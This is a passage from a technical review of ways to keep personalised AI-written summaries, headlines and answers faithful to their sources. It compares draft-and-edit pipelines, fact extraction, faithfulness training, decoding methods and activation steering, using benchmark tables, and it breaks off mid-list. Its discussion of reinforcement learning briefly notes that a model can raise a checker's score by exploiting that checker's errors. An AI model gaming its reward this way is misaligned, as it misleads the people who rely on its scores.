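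Llama 3.3 70B's breakage rate fell from 5.6% to 1.1% with one relevant preference. It fell from 5.5% to 1.2% with irrelevant preferences, and from 6.9% to 1.2% with a mixture. Robustness error, which also counts responses that ignore the preference, fell in all four models tested:

| Model | Preference in the prompt | Pref-Aligner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.0% | 6.5% |
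| Mixtral 8x7B | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.6% | 6.8% |

If the generator's draft matches the answer the model gives without preferences, the edit must have introduced any new error. The 1.1% is then roughly the share of correct drafts that the aligner makes incorrect, although some of it could be noise from running the model again.

The gain in accuracy seems to have made Llama 3.3 70B slightly less responsive to preferences. Robustness error can't exceed the sum of breakage and alignment failure, so alignment failure was at least 5.4% (6.5% robustness error minus 1.1% breakage), compared with 4.4% when the preference was in the original prompt.

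Pref-Aligner may not raise overall accuracy either. For every 1,000 questions that Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly without a preference in the prompt, adding a preference made 56 answers wrong but also corrected about 47 that had been wrong, for a total of 991 correct answers. Pref-Aligner makes 11 wrong. If the aligner follows its instruction not to answer the question again, it will correct few wrong drafts, and the total will be close to 989. The clearer benefit is that a user's stated preference is much less likely to change whether the answer is right.

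These questions are also easy to edit safely, because each has one correct option and the preferences describe only how to present the answer. The aligner has to preserve only that choice, rather than every name, number and cause in a summary.

### Errors that editing adds

*Same Verdict, Different Readers* (Wen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which models rewrote finished fact-checks for invented readers. Each model received the claim, the verdict, the evidence, the original explanation and a profile of the reader, including education, interests and thinking style. The test used 271 claims, with ten readers for each. A rewrite passed if at least two of three model judges found that it kept the verdict, made only supported claims and did not overstate the evidence. The three judges also played the readers and compared each rewrite with the original.

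| Model that rewrote the explanation | Passed the accuracy check | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 85.6% |

The last column averages the results from the three simulated readers. They preferred Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites more often than GPT-5.6 Luna's, although Claude's failed the accuracy check about seven times as often. A developer who chose an editor by reader preference alone could therefore choose an inaccurate one. The two GPT models may have had an advantage, because GPT-5.6 Luna was one of the readers and favoured the GPT rewrites much more than the other two readers did.

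Some failures may have carried over from the original explanations, but Wen and colleagues kept only claims for which a model could write accurate explanations in four styles, which probably made the test easier. The results show that the choice of editor matters a great deal, even when the editor can see the evidence.

A rewrite can lose qualifications without stating anything false. Wen and colleagues also trained their own rewriter, and one of the claims it addressed was that plants could absorb all the extra carbon dioxide. For a reader described as deliberative, it wrote a long explanation, which mentioned that the evidence did not measure how much plants and oceans could absorb. For a reader described as intuitive, it wrote two short sentences that gave the verdict and the main reason but left out this limitation. Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader needs to decide.

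Models lose details when they rewrite text, even when they aren't adapting it to anyone. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports on 91,953 abstracts rewritten by 23 model versions. The rewrites stayed close to the originals in overall meaning but dropped some numbers and capitalised terms, and how many they dropped depended on the model. In *CHASE* (2026), where models rewrote documents to rank higher in search, an audit of 3,472 accepted rewrites found fabricated content in 3.4%. Another model carried out the audit, so this rate is an estimate.

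Errors also accumulate over repeated edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested models on long series of editing tasks in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the documents' content. These edits were much more demanding than a change of tone, but if a user asks for a shorter version and then a friendlier one, it is still safer to return to the neutral draft each time than to edit the latest version.

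### An editor that cannot see the source

The comparison of summarisers in *Comparative Personalization for Multi-document Summarization* includes a draft-and-edit system that failed badly. The paper's own system, ComPSum, summarises several news articles or product reviews on one subject. It works in three steps:

1. It retrieves five documents the user has written on similar subjects. It pairs each with a document by someone else on the same subject, choosing the one that differs most.
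2. A model compares the pairs and describes the user's writing style and the kinds of content the user focuses on.
3. A model writes the summary from the new documents, this description and the user's five documents, with an instruction to include only content from the new documents.

ComPSum therefore analyses the user separately, but its summary writer still sees the source and the user information together. Four of the five competing systems also write from both at once. The fifth, Rehearsal, starts with a general summary and revises it repeatedly, using suggestions from one model that plays the user and another that supervises. Neither model sees the source documents when suggesting changes.

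The table shows factual support as a percentage, measured with FActScore. Each range covers three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.3 70B.

| System | News | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| ComPSum | 98.0–98.6 | 96.5–98.7 |
| Four systems that write from both at once | 97.1–98.8 | 96.8–98.8 |
| Rehearsal | 21.7–23.2 | 53.2–62.0 |

Rehearsal starts from a neutral draft, but its suggested changes often added information that only the user's profile contained. As a result, many of its final summaries resembled the user's own documents more than the ones they were supposed to summarise. Pref-Aligner's editor also works without a source document, but its user information is a short preference about presentation, which contains few facts to import, whereas Rehearsal's profiles are full of facts about other events and products.

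Rehearsal also had by far the best personalisation scores. In the test, a model receives some documents by one user and two summaries written for different users, and picks the summary that matches the documents. For writing style, it picked correctly at least 95% of the time with Rehearsal's summaries and 54% to 60% of the time with ComPSum's. But a summary filled with a user's own material is easy to match. Measuring a headline's personalisation by its similarity to past clicks has the same weakness.

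ComPSum's factual support was similar to that of the other four systems, so its analysis of the user apparently neither reduced nor improved accuracy. The high scores show that a model can write from the source and user information together and still support nearly all its claims, at least when the user information consists of separate articles or reviews. The comparison included no unpersonalised summaries, so it can't show whether personalisation caused some of the remaining errors. Omissions also don't lower the score.

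### Extracting facts from meetings

FRAME, the meeting summariser in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, uses extract and select. A GPT-4o model carries out each step:

1. Extract facts from the transcript. Each fact consists of a claim and the context needed to understand it. The prompt tells the model to skip filler and tentative remarks such as "Maybe we should...".
2. Check the facts against the transcript, removing unsupported claims and adding important ones that are missing.
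3. Label each fact as a decision, action item, insight or context, and score its relevance from 1 to 10. About 40% of the facts remain after this step.
4. Arrange the facts in an outline, with decisions and the highest-scoring facts as its main points.
5. Write the summary using only these facts, then review it for errors.

SCOPE introduces information about the reader at step 3, where the model answers nine questions as if it were the reader before selecting facts. The first three cover the reader's existing knowledge, current project, and interests and goals. The next four cover which facts are relevant and why, whether anything is urgent, what needs simplifying, and how each selected fact would be useful. The last two cover which facts are irrelevant and which were hard to classify. The model also has the reader's profile in steps 4 and 5, so only extraction and checking are done without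 user information.

SCOPE is meant to reduce what the paper calls profile hallucination, in which a false picture of the reader distorts which content the model selects. For example, a model that wrongly treats an engineer as responsible for the budget might fill the summary with costs. Written answers give the model a stable description to work from and let a developer see why it chose a fact. But they can also contain guesses, because the model has to produce an answer about the reader's current project even if the profile gives only a job title.

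The table compares median hallucination scores from an automatic judge on a scale up to 5, where lower is better. QMSum contains transcripts of real meetings, and FAME contains simulated ones.

| Method | QMSum | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reader | 3 | 4 |
| FRAME, no reader | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o playing the reader | 4 | 3 |
| FRAME playing the reader | 3 | 2 |
| FRAME with SCOPE | 2 | 1 |

Extracting facts first was associated with fewer hallucinations, whether or not the summary was tailored to a reader. SCOPE scored one point better than role-playing, but on QMSum the personalised summaries still scored worse than FRAME's impersonal ones. The scores are coarse medians with wide variation, and GPT-4o judged its own summaries.

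The evidence that SCOPE suits readers better than role-playing is mixed. The paper's text describes improvements on all seven measures of fit, but the published medians show improvements on only four for FAME. For QMSum, the medians show one improvement, in how well the summary served the reader's goals, and one decline, in the ordering of information. Median factuality was the same for both methods on both datasets.

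Five people also compared summaries for 20 pairs of a meeting and a reader. The summaries came from SCOPE, a model told to tailor the summary to the reader, and a model told to play the reader. SCOPE had the best median rank. On the same kind of scale, the median factuality score was 2 for SCOPE, 2.5 for tailoring and 3.5 for role-playing. SCOPE ranked first alone on four of the seven measures and tied for first on the other three. The difference between tailoring and role-playing suggests that asking a model to write for a reader is safer than asking it to play that reader.

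The value of separate steps is less clear. When the researchers merged extraction with relevance scoring in FRAME without a reader, the hallucination score rose from 1 to 5 and the omission score from 1 to 4. They conclude that a model should not extract and evaluate facts at the same time. But putting every step into a single prompt raised the hallucination score only to 2, so the number of merged steps can't fully explain the errors. Some steps may also be unnecessary with a strong model. Only 8 of 150 extracted facts needed revision, and removing the check in step 2 caused no measurable loss with GPT-4o.

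Extraction also limits what any reader can receive. A tentative remark about moving a deadline may be filler to most people at a meeting but important to the person whose work depends on that deadline. If step 1 doesn't extract the remark, SCOPE can't select it for that person.

### When the right answer depends on the user

Withholding user information is dangerous when the correct answer depends on that information. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks what to take for a headache. Ibuprofen would be a reasonable suggestion for many adults, but with warfarin it raises the risk of serious bleeding. A neutral draft that recommends ibuprofen is wrong for this user, and Pref-Aligner's prompt tells the aligner not to answer the question again.

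A draft written without the user's history can't answer questions that depend on it. Okite and colleagues' test can't reveal this problem, because they chose questions whose answers don't depend on the user. In PFQABench, by Sun and colleagues, half of the questions need the user's history.

The developer can treat any fact that would change the correct answer as part of the question, so the generator receives the warfarin entry. A preference for short answers and the user's belief that ibuprofen is harmless go only to the editor, which can use them to choose the length and explain the risk. This sorting can also go wrong, and missing the warfarin entry could do far more harm than including an irrelevant one. For medical questions, the generator should therefore receive any health information that might matter.

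Extract and select can also solve this if the source covers the exceptions. The model can extract the usual advice and the warning about warfarin, then select what applies to this user. Every reader's text should include the warning, because the profile may not list all their medicines.

### Choosing between the two forms

Drafting from the source and then editing for the user suits short answers where user information affects only tone, length or vocabulary. The two steps take two model calls. A checker can compare the edited text with the draft to find any claims that the edit added or changed. If the edited text fails the check, the system can show the user the unedited draft.

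Extracting facts first and then selecting from them for each reader is better for long documents whose readers need different facts, such as a meeting transcript that concerns both the finance team and the engineers. This also makes omissions easier to trace. If a summary leaves out a refund, for example, and the refund is also missing from the fact list, extraction failed. If the refund is on the list, selection or writing failed.

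For a single reader, both forms take more computation than writing the personalised text directly, and the FRAME paper lists slower output and greater computing requirements among its limitations. With many readers, the system can reuse the draft or the fact list. To personalise a 1,500-word article directly for 1,000 readers, a model processes 1.5 million words of source text. With a 100-word draft, it processes the article once and the draft 1,000 times, or about 101,500 words in total. Most of this saving disappears if the editor or a checker has to read the full article for every reader.

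## Training and decoding methods that keep the text close to the source

A developer who can train the model, or control how it chooses each word, has more ways to prevent unsupported claims. Researchers have tested most of these methods on ordinary summaries and answers, without user information. The main exception is FPG, a headline generator that Yang and colleagues designed to be personalised and factually consistent.

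### How FPG uses a click history

FPG starts from the pretrained generator BART and adds the user's clicks in three steps:

1. A small network turns each clicked headline j into a vector e_j.
2. As the model encodes the article, it compares the article with each click. This gives each click a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. Information from the most similar clicks enters the model's representation of the article.
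3. The same weights produce the user vector, u = Σ α_j e_j, which replaces the opening marker of the headline.

Suppose an article about a swimming pool has a similarity score of 2 with a clicked story about swimming and 0 with each of two clicked stories about golf. The swimming story gets a weight of 0.79 and each golf story gets about 0.11. If all three stories had been about golf, each would get a weight of one third, so the weighting does not reduce the influence of a history that is entirely irrelevant.

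Yang and colleagues train their headline model in four stages. The model first learns to write headlines from about 100,000 articles. They left out the articles they needed later, because a model that had already learned from those articles did not learn to adapt headlines to users. They then freeze the generator and train the network that processes users' clicks. In the third stage, they train everything together on the original headlines of clicked articles, pairing each article with at most five users so that stories almost everyone clicks do not dominate. In the last stage, they train the model for factual consistency.

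### Contrasting faithful headlines with corrupted ones

In this last stage, the model sees a faithful headline y⁺ and a corrupted headline y⁻ for the same article x and click history c. Yang and colleagues took the faithful headlines from those with high accuracy scores, and made the corrupted ones by using rules to insert factual errors. Training minimises the average of

L = −log P(y⁺ | x, c) − log(1 − P(y⁻ | x, c)).

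The first term shrinks as the model gives the faithful headline a higher probability, and the second shrinks as the model gives the corrupted headline a lower one. Ordinary training uses only the first term, so it never directly penalises a headline that is right except for one name.

The second term may have had little effect. Its push against the corrupted headline is proportional to P / (1 − P), where P, judging by the formula, seems to be the probability of the whole headline. If each word in a ten-word headline had a probability of 0.5, P would be about 0.001, and the push against the headline would be about a thousandth as strong as the push towards the faithful one. Applying the term to single words would avoid this.

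The last stage was also brief, with one pass over 6,346 examples at a learning rate 300 times lower than in the previous stage. Yang and colleagues did not test FPG without this stage, so its contribution is unknown. Corrupted headlines would address personalisation errors more directly if the wrong names came from the user's click history, but the paper does not describe choosing names this way.

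### How much FPG personalises

FPG scored higher than BART for consistency with the article. The table also shows personalisation, which Yang and colleagues measured by how similar the headlines were to the titles the user had clicked.

| Generator | Consistency | Average similarity to clicks | Similarity to the closest click |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no user information | 86.67 | 2.72 | 17.13 |
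| FPG | 89.26 | 2.88 | 17.27 |
| Four PENS models | 50.16–52.74 | 3.31–3.93 | 20.04–22.73 |

FPG's average similarity is only 0.16 above BART's, while the PENS models are 0.59 to 1.21 above BART's. On similarity to the closest click, FPG and BART score almost the same. Much of FPG's consistency may therefore come from starting with BART and personalising very little. Its 2.6-point lead over BART in consistency is hard to interpret because it was measured with FactCC, which was trained on rule-generated errors much like those in FPG's last training stage.

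FPG may still use information about the user despite its low similarity, since some of the PENS models' higher similarity may come from wrongly inserted names. FPG's headlines also shared slightly more words with headlines that annotators wrote to suit their own tastes (27.33 against BART's 26.27), though extra training on news could also explain that. For the golf article, FPG and BART both correctly credited Justin Rose and mentioned Tiger Woods, even though BART had no information about the user.

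Running FPG twice on the same articles, with a different user's clicks each time, would be more informative. If the headlines are nearly the same, FPG's consistency scores are weak evidence about how to personalise safely.

### Training on marked errors

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, used mistakes that models had made rather than errors inserted by rules. Four small models summarised news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked the words that the source did not support. Most words in the unfaithful summaries were accurate; for Llama 3.1 8B, the marked words made up between 8% and 23% of an unfaithful summary, depending on the dataset. Penalising the whole summary would therefore also discourage a lot of accurate text.

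Huang and colleagues compared three ways of using the marks, alongside ordinary training on the clean summaries:

- Gradient ascent reverses the usual training signal for the marked words. It minimises log p, where p is a marked word's probability.
- Unlikelihood training minimises −log(1 − p) for each marked word. This is the second term of FPG's loss, applied word by word.
- Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on clean summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds part of the first copy's change in weights to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

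The difference between gradient ascent and unlikelihood training matters when p, the probability the model gives to an error, is already small. As p approaches zero, the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), levels off at zero, while the gradient ascent loss, log p, keeps falling without limit, so gradient ascent keeps lowering p after the error has become unlikely. This fits the results, in which gradient ascent helped only when the errors had a weight of about 0.01 in training, and larger weights could leave the model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training still helped at a weight of 0.7.

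The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's scores on AlignScore, an automatic measure of consistency with the source that runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | News (CNN/DailyMail) | Conversations | News (BBC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean summaries only | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.906 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| Task vector negation | 0.924 | 0.928 | 0.935 |

The gains are modest but consistent. A second measure, with GPT-4o as the judge, also favoured the latter two methods, but this is weaker evidence because GPT-4o had also marked the errors in the training data. Huang and colleagues did not check how often those marks were right. They also did not report the summaries' length or coverage, so some of the gain could come from shorter or less complete summaries.

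In one of their examples, a model confuses two people's roles, much like the swapped names in personalised headlines. In a chat, Robert offers to collect some balloons and asks Pam to text him the shop's address. The model trained only on clean summaries wrote that Robert would provide the address. After unlikelihood training, the model correctly wrote that he asked for it.

### Rewarding supported summaries

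In reinforcement learning, an automatic checker scores each summary the model writes and the score serves as the reward, so the training data doesn't need marked errors. In an early version, *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues trained T5-XXL, a large model at the time, on one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One part of the reward was an entailment model's estimate of the probability that the article supports the whole summary. Another part penalised T5-XXL for drifting too far from its original way of writing.

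| Training | Supported, according to the entailment model | Supported, according to people | Average length in tokens | Words that also appear in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 | 68.9% |
| Ordinary training without unsupported examples | 74.5% | 31.3% | 20.7 | 69.2% |
| Reward with a stronger penalty for drifting | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 | 72.1% |
| Reward with a weaker penalty for drifting | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 | 75.0% |

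The human ratings confirm a large improvement but show that the first column is far too optimistic. The same entailment model supplied both the reward and the score, so training could raise the score by exploiting the model's errors. The raters were also strict, answering "no" for any slight deviation from the article.

The summaries became 18% shorter and reused more of the article's words. Raters judged that 78.0% of the shorter summaries captured the important content, compared with 61.6% before. However, the shorter summaries may omit details that a reader with a particular interest needs.

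Training can use claim checkers to reward completeness directly. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write medical notes from doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4o listed the claims in each conversation and each note. Precision (P) is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, and recall (R) is the share of the conversation's claims that the note contains. The reward was proportional to their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The model wrote three notes for each conversation, and training favoured those with above-average rewards.

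Precision rose from 0.844 to 0.899 and recall from 0.646 to 0.692, so the notes did not become more accurate by leaving things out. On a second dataset, not used in training, precision rose from 0.886 to 0.908 and recall from 0.652 to 0.697. When GPT-5 compared notes from before and after training, it chose the new ones more often for completeness and brevity, but its choices were almost evenly split on factuality, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in coverage.

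A combined score can still reward an error. Suppose there are four facts about the Marsh Lane pool closure that every reader should receive:

| Summary | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, correct | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Three facts, all correct | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| All four facts, plus one false claim | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Precision alone does not distinguish the first summary from the second. F1 ranks the third summary highest, even if its false claim is that the council closed the pool because few people used it. A developer who considers such a false claim worse than an omission has to weight precision more heavily or give no reward to any summary that contains an unsupported claim about the event.

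Open-ended questions are harder because nobody can list every relevant fact, so there is no recall to measure. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that models rewarded only for precision learned to give much shorter answers. Rewarding the number of correct facts as well caused a different problem. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed a large number of correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward therefore had three parts:

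F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR.

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. R is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weight of detail and relevance. Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim counts for less than the one before. Across six benchmarks, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, while the number of supported claims rose by 23%. The checker used web searches as evidence, so these results measure factual accuracy, not faithfulness to a source document.

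Rewarding recall carries the opposite risk, that the model may include everything. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarise an AI agent's memory and subtracts a penalty for length from the reward. It measures precision and recall by having a second model reconstruct hidden parts of the record from the summary.

None of these four systems received user information during training. A developer who adapts them to personalised text should include profiles in the training prompts, because otherwise the model won't make the errors that profiles cause during training, and training can't correct them. The checker should also treat the source document and the profile as separate evidence, or training could reward the model for repeating the user's mistaken belief about the pool.

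### Comparing word scores with and without the source

Decoding methods leave the model's weights alone and change how it picks the next word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, describe context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice at each step, with and without the source document. If q is the request, x the source document and y the next word, the new score is

(1 + α) · logit(y | x, q) − α · logit(y | q).

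This equals the ordinary score plus α times the amount the document raised it. The added term raises the scores of words that the document makes more likely, relative to words that the model would have favoured without the document. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding.

In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but when asked how many the country has won, the model LLaMA still generates the answer "two". The table shows how the method could correct this error, using invented scores and only two possible answers, "two" and "three".

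| | Score for "two" | Score for "three" | Probability of "three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| With the document | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.85 |

The method helped most with models that had no instruction tuning. When researchers replaced the answer in a passage with a random name, LLaMA 30B followed the passage 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the method. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 11B improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on the unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Current assistants are instruction-tuned, so their gains would probably be closer to FLAN-T5's.

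Comparing each word's probability with and without the source also does little to keep the model from confusing people's roles. An article about Justin Rose that mentions Tiger Woods makes both names more likely, so the formula can raise the score of "Woods" along with that of "Rose".

### Turning user information up or down

The same calculation works for user information. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, compare the model's scores with and without a statement about the user, u, and adjust the difference:

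logit(y | x, u) + λ · [logit(y | x, u) − logit(y | x)].

At λ = 0 the user information has its normal effect, and at λ = −1 it has none. Values in between weaken the effect, and positive values strengthen it.

Take the earlier example in which a profile that mentions Councillor Hale adds 0.5 to Hale's score, although Councillor Reed proposed the closure:

| λ | Reed | Hale | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
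| −1 (no user information) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 0 (normal effect) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

Hale still scores slightly higher than the correct name when the profile's influence is halved. A lower λ would correct the name but also weaken every useful effect of the profile, such as a mention of the reader's season ticket.

He et al. mostly studied how to strengthen personalisation. Fifteen people rated film descriptions as more personalised when λ was higher. At λ = 3, the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice science questions fell by at most 4.6%, even when the added statement was irrelevant or false ("Math is not real").

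However, multiple-choice accuracy can miss errors in longer text. When a user who liked comedies asked about *Blade Runner 2049*, the model at λ = −1 described it plainly as a science fiction film. At the strongest setting shown, it described humorous exchanges between the film's androids and called one actor's delivery campy comic relief. A reader could come away with a false idea of the film, though He and colleagues present this output as successful adaptation.

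Their most relevant result for noisy histories comes from a test in which the model paraphrased a tweet in the user's style, given the user's past tweets. Word overlap with the real tweet was 0.40 without the history, 0.39 with the history at its normal strength, and 0.42 with its influence weakened (λ = −0.5). The weakened history may have done slightly better because most of the past tweets were irrelevant. The differences are small, and word overlap does not measure accuracy. Values of λ beyond about 4 in either direction tended to produce garbled text.

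Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, create a similar contrast inside the model. They find the attention heads that contribute most to user-specific writing, run the model with and without those heads, and amplify the difference. With Llama 3 8B, this gave slightly more word overlap with reference headlines than context-aware decoding (0.179 against 0.168), but less with the titles of academic papers (0.324 against 0.353). They report no measure of factual consistency, so it is unclear whether amplifying these heads also produces more false names.

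A personalised summariser could in principle use both contrasts, strengthening the influence of the source article and weakening that of the user profile. This is an inference from the two formulas, and neither study tested them together. The effect would depend on what the developer removes from the second run. Removing both the article and the profile would amplify both, including any false belief in the profile, while removing only the article would amplify only what the article adds.

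### Checking unfinished sentences

An entailment model can also guide word choice directly, but these models are trained on complete sentences, while a language model chooses each word before the sentence is finished. An earlier method had the language model complete the summary for every candidate word and then checked the result. This is slow, and it can reject a good word because of a mistake later in that summary.

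Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to judge unfinished text. A partial sentence counts as supported if the source supports some sensible completion of it. If the source says that Councillor Hale spoke against the closure, "Councillor Hale" is supported, but "The councillor who proposed the closure was Hale" is not. This makes the method better suited to catching swapped names than a method that contrasts single words.

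At each step, the checker estimates the probability p that the source supports the text so far plus a candidate word. If p is below 0.5, the word's score changes by

λ · log(p / (1 − p)),

which is negative. Words with a higher p keep their original scores. Suppose the profile has given Hale a probability of 0.52 and Reed 0.40, and the checker gives Hale a p of 0.1. With λ = 1, the penalty is about 2.2. Hale's probability falls to 0.11 and Reed's rises to 0.74.

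Harary and colleagues tested the method on news summaries by Llama models. The table shows the average percentage of a summary's sentences that a separate, larger checker marked as supported. It also shows the time per summary for the BBC articles.

| Model and method | BBC articles | CNN/DailyMail articles | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, ordinary decoding | 66.7 | 71.7 | 1.7 |
| 1B, context-aware decoding | 70.1 | 75.5 | 13.3 |
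| 1B, checking completed trial summaries | 70.9 | 75.9 | 114.1 |
| 1B, PrefixNLI | 74.8 | 79.2 | 4.8 |
| 8B, ordinary decoding | 81.5 | 87.9 | 5.3 |
| 8B, PrefixNLI | 87.0 | 90.8 | 7.2 |

PrefixNLI was the most accurate of the methods Harary et al. compared, though they ran the other two only with the smallest model. The time they report for context-aware decoding looks too high for a method that mainly runs the model twice. He et al. found that a similar contrastive method roughly doubled the computation, so the difference in speed may partly reflect how Harary et al. implemented context-aware decoding.

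The checker is weakest at the start of a sentence, where little text is available. In the first third of a sentence, its F1 score for detecting unsupported text was 27.0 out of 100. Headlines often name their subject first, so the checker might miss a false name there. The method also needs the model's raw scores, which many commercial services do not provide.

Personalised text raises a further difficulty because the checker is given only the source document. It would probably penalise "As a season-ticket holder, you" as unsupported, even if the user's profile records the ticket. To test each claim against the right evidence, the checker would have to classify the claim as being about the reader or the event before the sentence is complete.

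## Correcting the model's internal state while it writes

Decoding methods adjust a model's word scores after the model has calculated them. Steering changes the internal activations from which the model calculates those scores. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun and colleagues present Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS), a steering method for errors caused by user history.

They call an error personalisation-induced only if the model is right without the user's history and wrong with it. But their main scores count every wrong answer given with the history, even when the model would also have been wrong without it.

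### How user history might displace a fact

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, and the final layer's state determines the probabilities of the next token. Let h(x) be the hidden state at some layer when the model receives only the question x, and h(x, u) the state when it also receives the user's history u. The history has then shifted the state by

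v_u = h(x, u) − h(x).

Sun and colleagues argue that the direction in which the state moves to make an answer more personal overlaps with the direction that affects whether it is correct, so a shift towards the user's past chats also moves the state away from the correct answer. They call this overlap entanglement. If the two directions were at right angles, history could make an answer more personal without affecting its accuracy.

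They support this account with three kinds of evidence. First, they calculated how strongly each layer favoured the correct answer, with and without history. In cases where adding history had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the history made the correct answer less likely from the middle layers onwards. In cases where the question needed the history, the history made the correct answer more likely in the later layers. Both effects were largest near the final layer.

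Second, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's states to tell these two groups of questions apart. It did little better than chance in the early layers and much better in the later ones. Third, they compared Llama 3.1 8B's final-layer states for answers written with and without history. The states were less similar when the answer with history was wrong.

This evidence suggests where history affects an answer, but it does not suggest that the directions overlap, because none of the three results includes a measurement of the angle between the shift and a factual direction. Late layers are closest to the output, so anything that changes the answer should show up there. The third result would probably appear whatever caused the error, because a wrong answer uses different words from a right one and the researchers averaged the states over those words.

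Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, added false claims to questions given to three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and kept the cases where a claim turned a right answer into a wrong one. They then measured the angle between the resulting shift in the model's internal state and the vector that the model uses to score the correct answer. The average cosine was between −0.06 and −0.15, which corresponds to slightly more than a right angle (about 93 to 99 degrees).

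The correct answer's score dropped mostly in the last fifth of the layers, which matches the location Sun and colleagues reported. But the angles suggest that misleading text shifts the model's internal state mostly at a right angle to the correct answer's direction and only slightly against it. Both accounts can still be true, because a large shift can lower a score even at nearly a right angle, and Zhang and Lin tested false claims rather than user histories.

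Other work supports the late-layer location but does not settle the mechanism. *Memory vs. Context?* tested 31 models and found that a preference for the prompt or for learned knowledge became readable mainly in late layers. Zhang and colleagues' study of preference heads instead traces personalisation to a limited set of attention heads. Attention heads add their output to the hidden state, so they could produce the shift that Sun and colleagues describe.

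### A test with two kinds of question

Sun and colleagues' benchmark, PFQABench, has 500 simulated users with about 100 chat sessions each. The histories come from LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory in chat assistants. Each user has one personal question that requires the history and one factual question that does not.

The 500 factual questions come from two collections, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Sun and colleagues matched them to users in three steps:

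1. They converted every chat session and factual question into a vector, and retrieved the ten most similar questions for each session.
2. They pooled the results for each user and ranked the questions by how often they appeared and by their highest similarity to any one session.
3. They kept the top 100 for each user and sampled one of them.

For instance, a question about which of two Italian directors was born first might be paired with the history of a user who has often discussed a holiday in Rome. The history is on a related subject but does not contain the answer. Half of the questions of each kind were used for training and half for testing.

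This design is meant to expose errors, so its error rates do not describe ordinary use. The personal questions also test only whether a model can recall what a user said, not whether it adapts its tone, selects useful details or explains a subject at the right level.

### How FPPS changes the hidden state

FPPS first chooses a layer. For each layer, it calculates the perplexity of the correct answer, a measure of how unexpected the answer is:

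PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t),

where T is the number of tokens in the correct answer and p_t is the probability that the layer gives to token t. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of 0.1, it is 10. The effect of history at that layer is

Δ = |PPL with history − PPL without history| / PPL with history.

In this example, if history raised the perplexity from 2 to 10, Δ would be 0.8. FPPS ranks the layers by Δ separately for questions where history made the answer worse and questions that needed history, then picks the layer that ranks best across both groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 25 of 32.

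The second step is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden state at this layer. Its output is

p̂ = σ(W h(x, u) + b),

where W and b are learned and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe learns to give high values to factual questions that history spoiled and low values to personal questions that history made answerable. Sun and colleagues interpret p̂ as the risk that user history is distorting a fact.

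FPPS then uses p̂ to change the state, in one of three ways:

- FPPS-H, the hard version, removes the whole shift when p̂ is at or above a threshold τ. The new state is h(x, u) − v_u. Below the threshold, it changes nothing.
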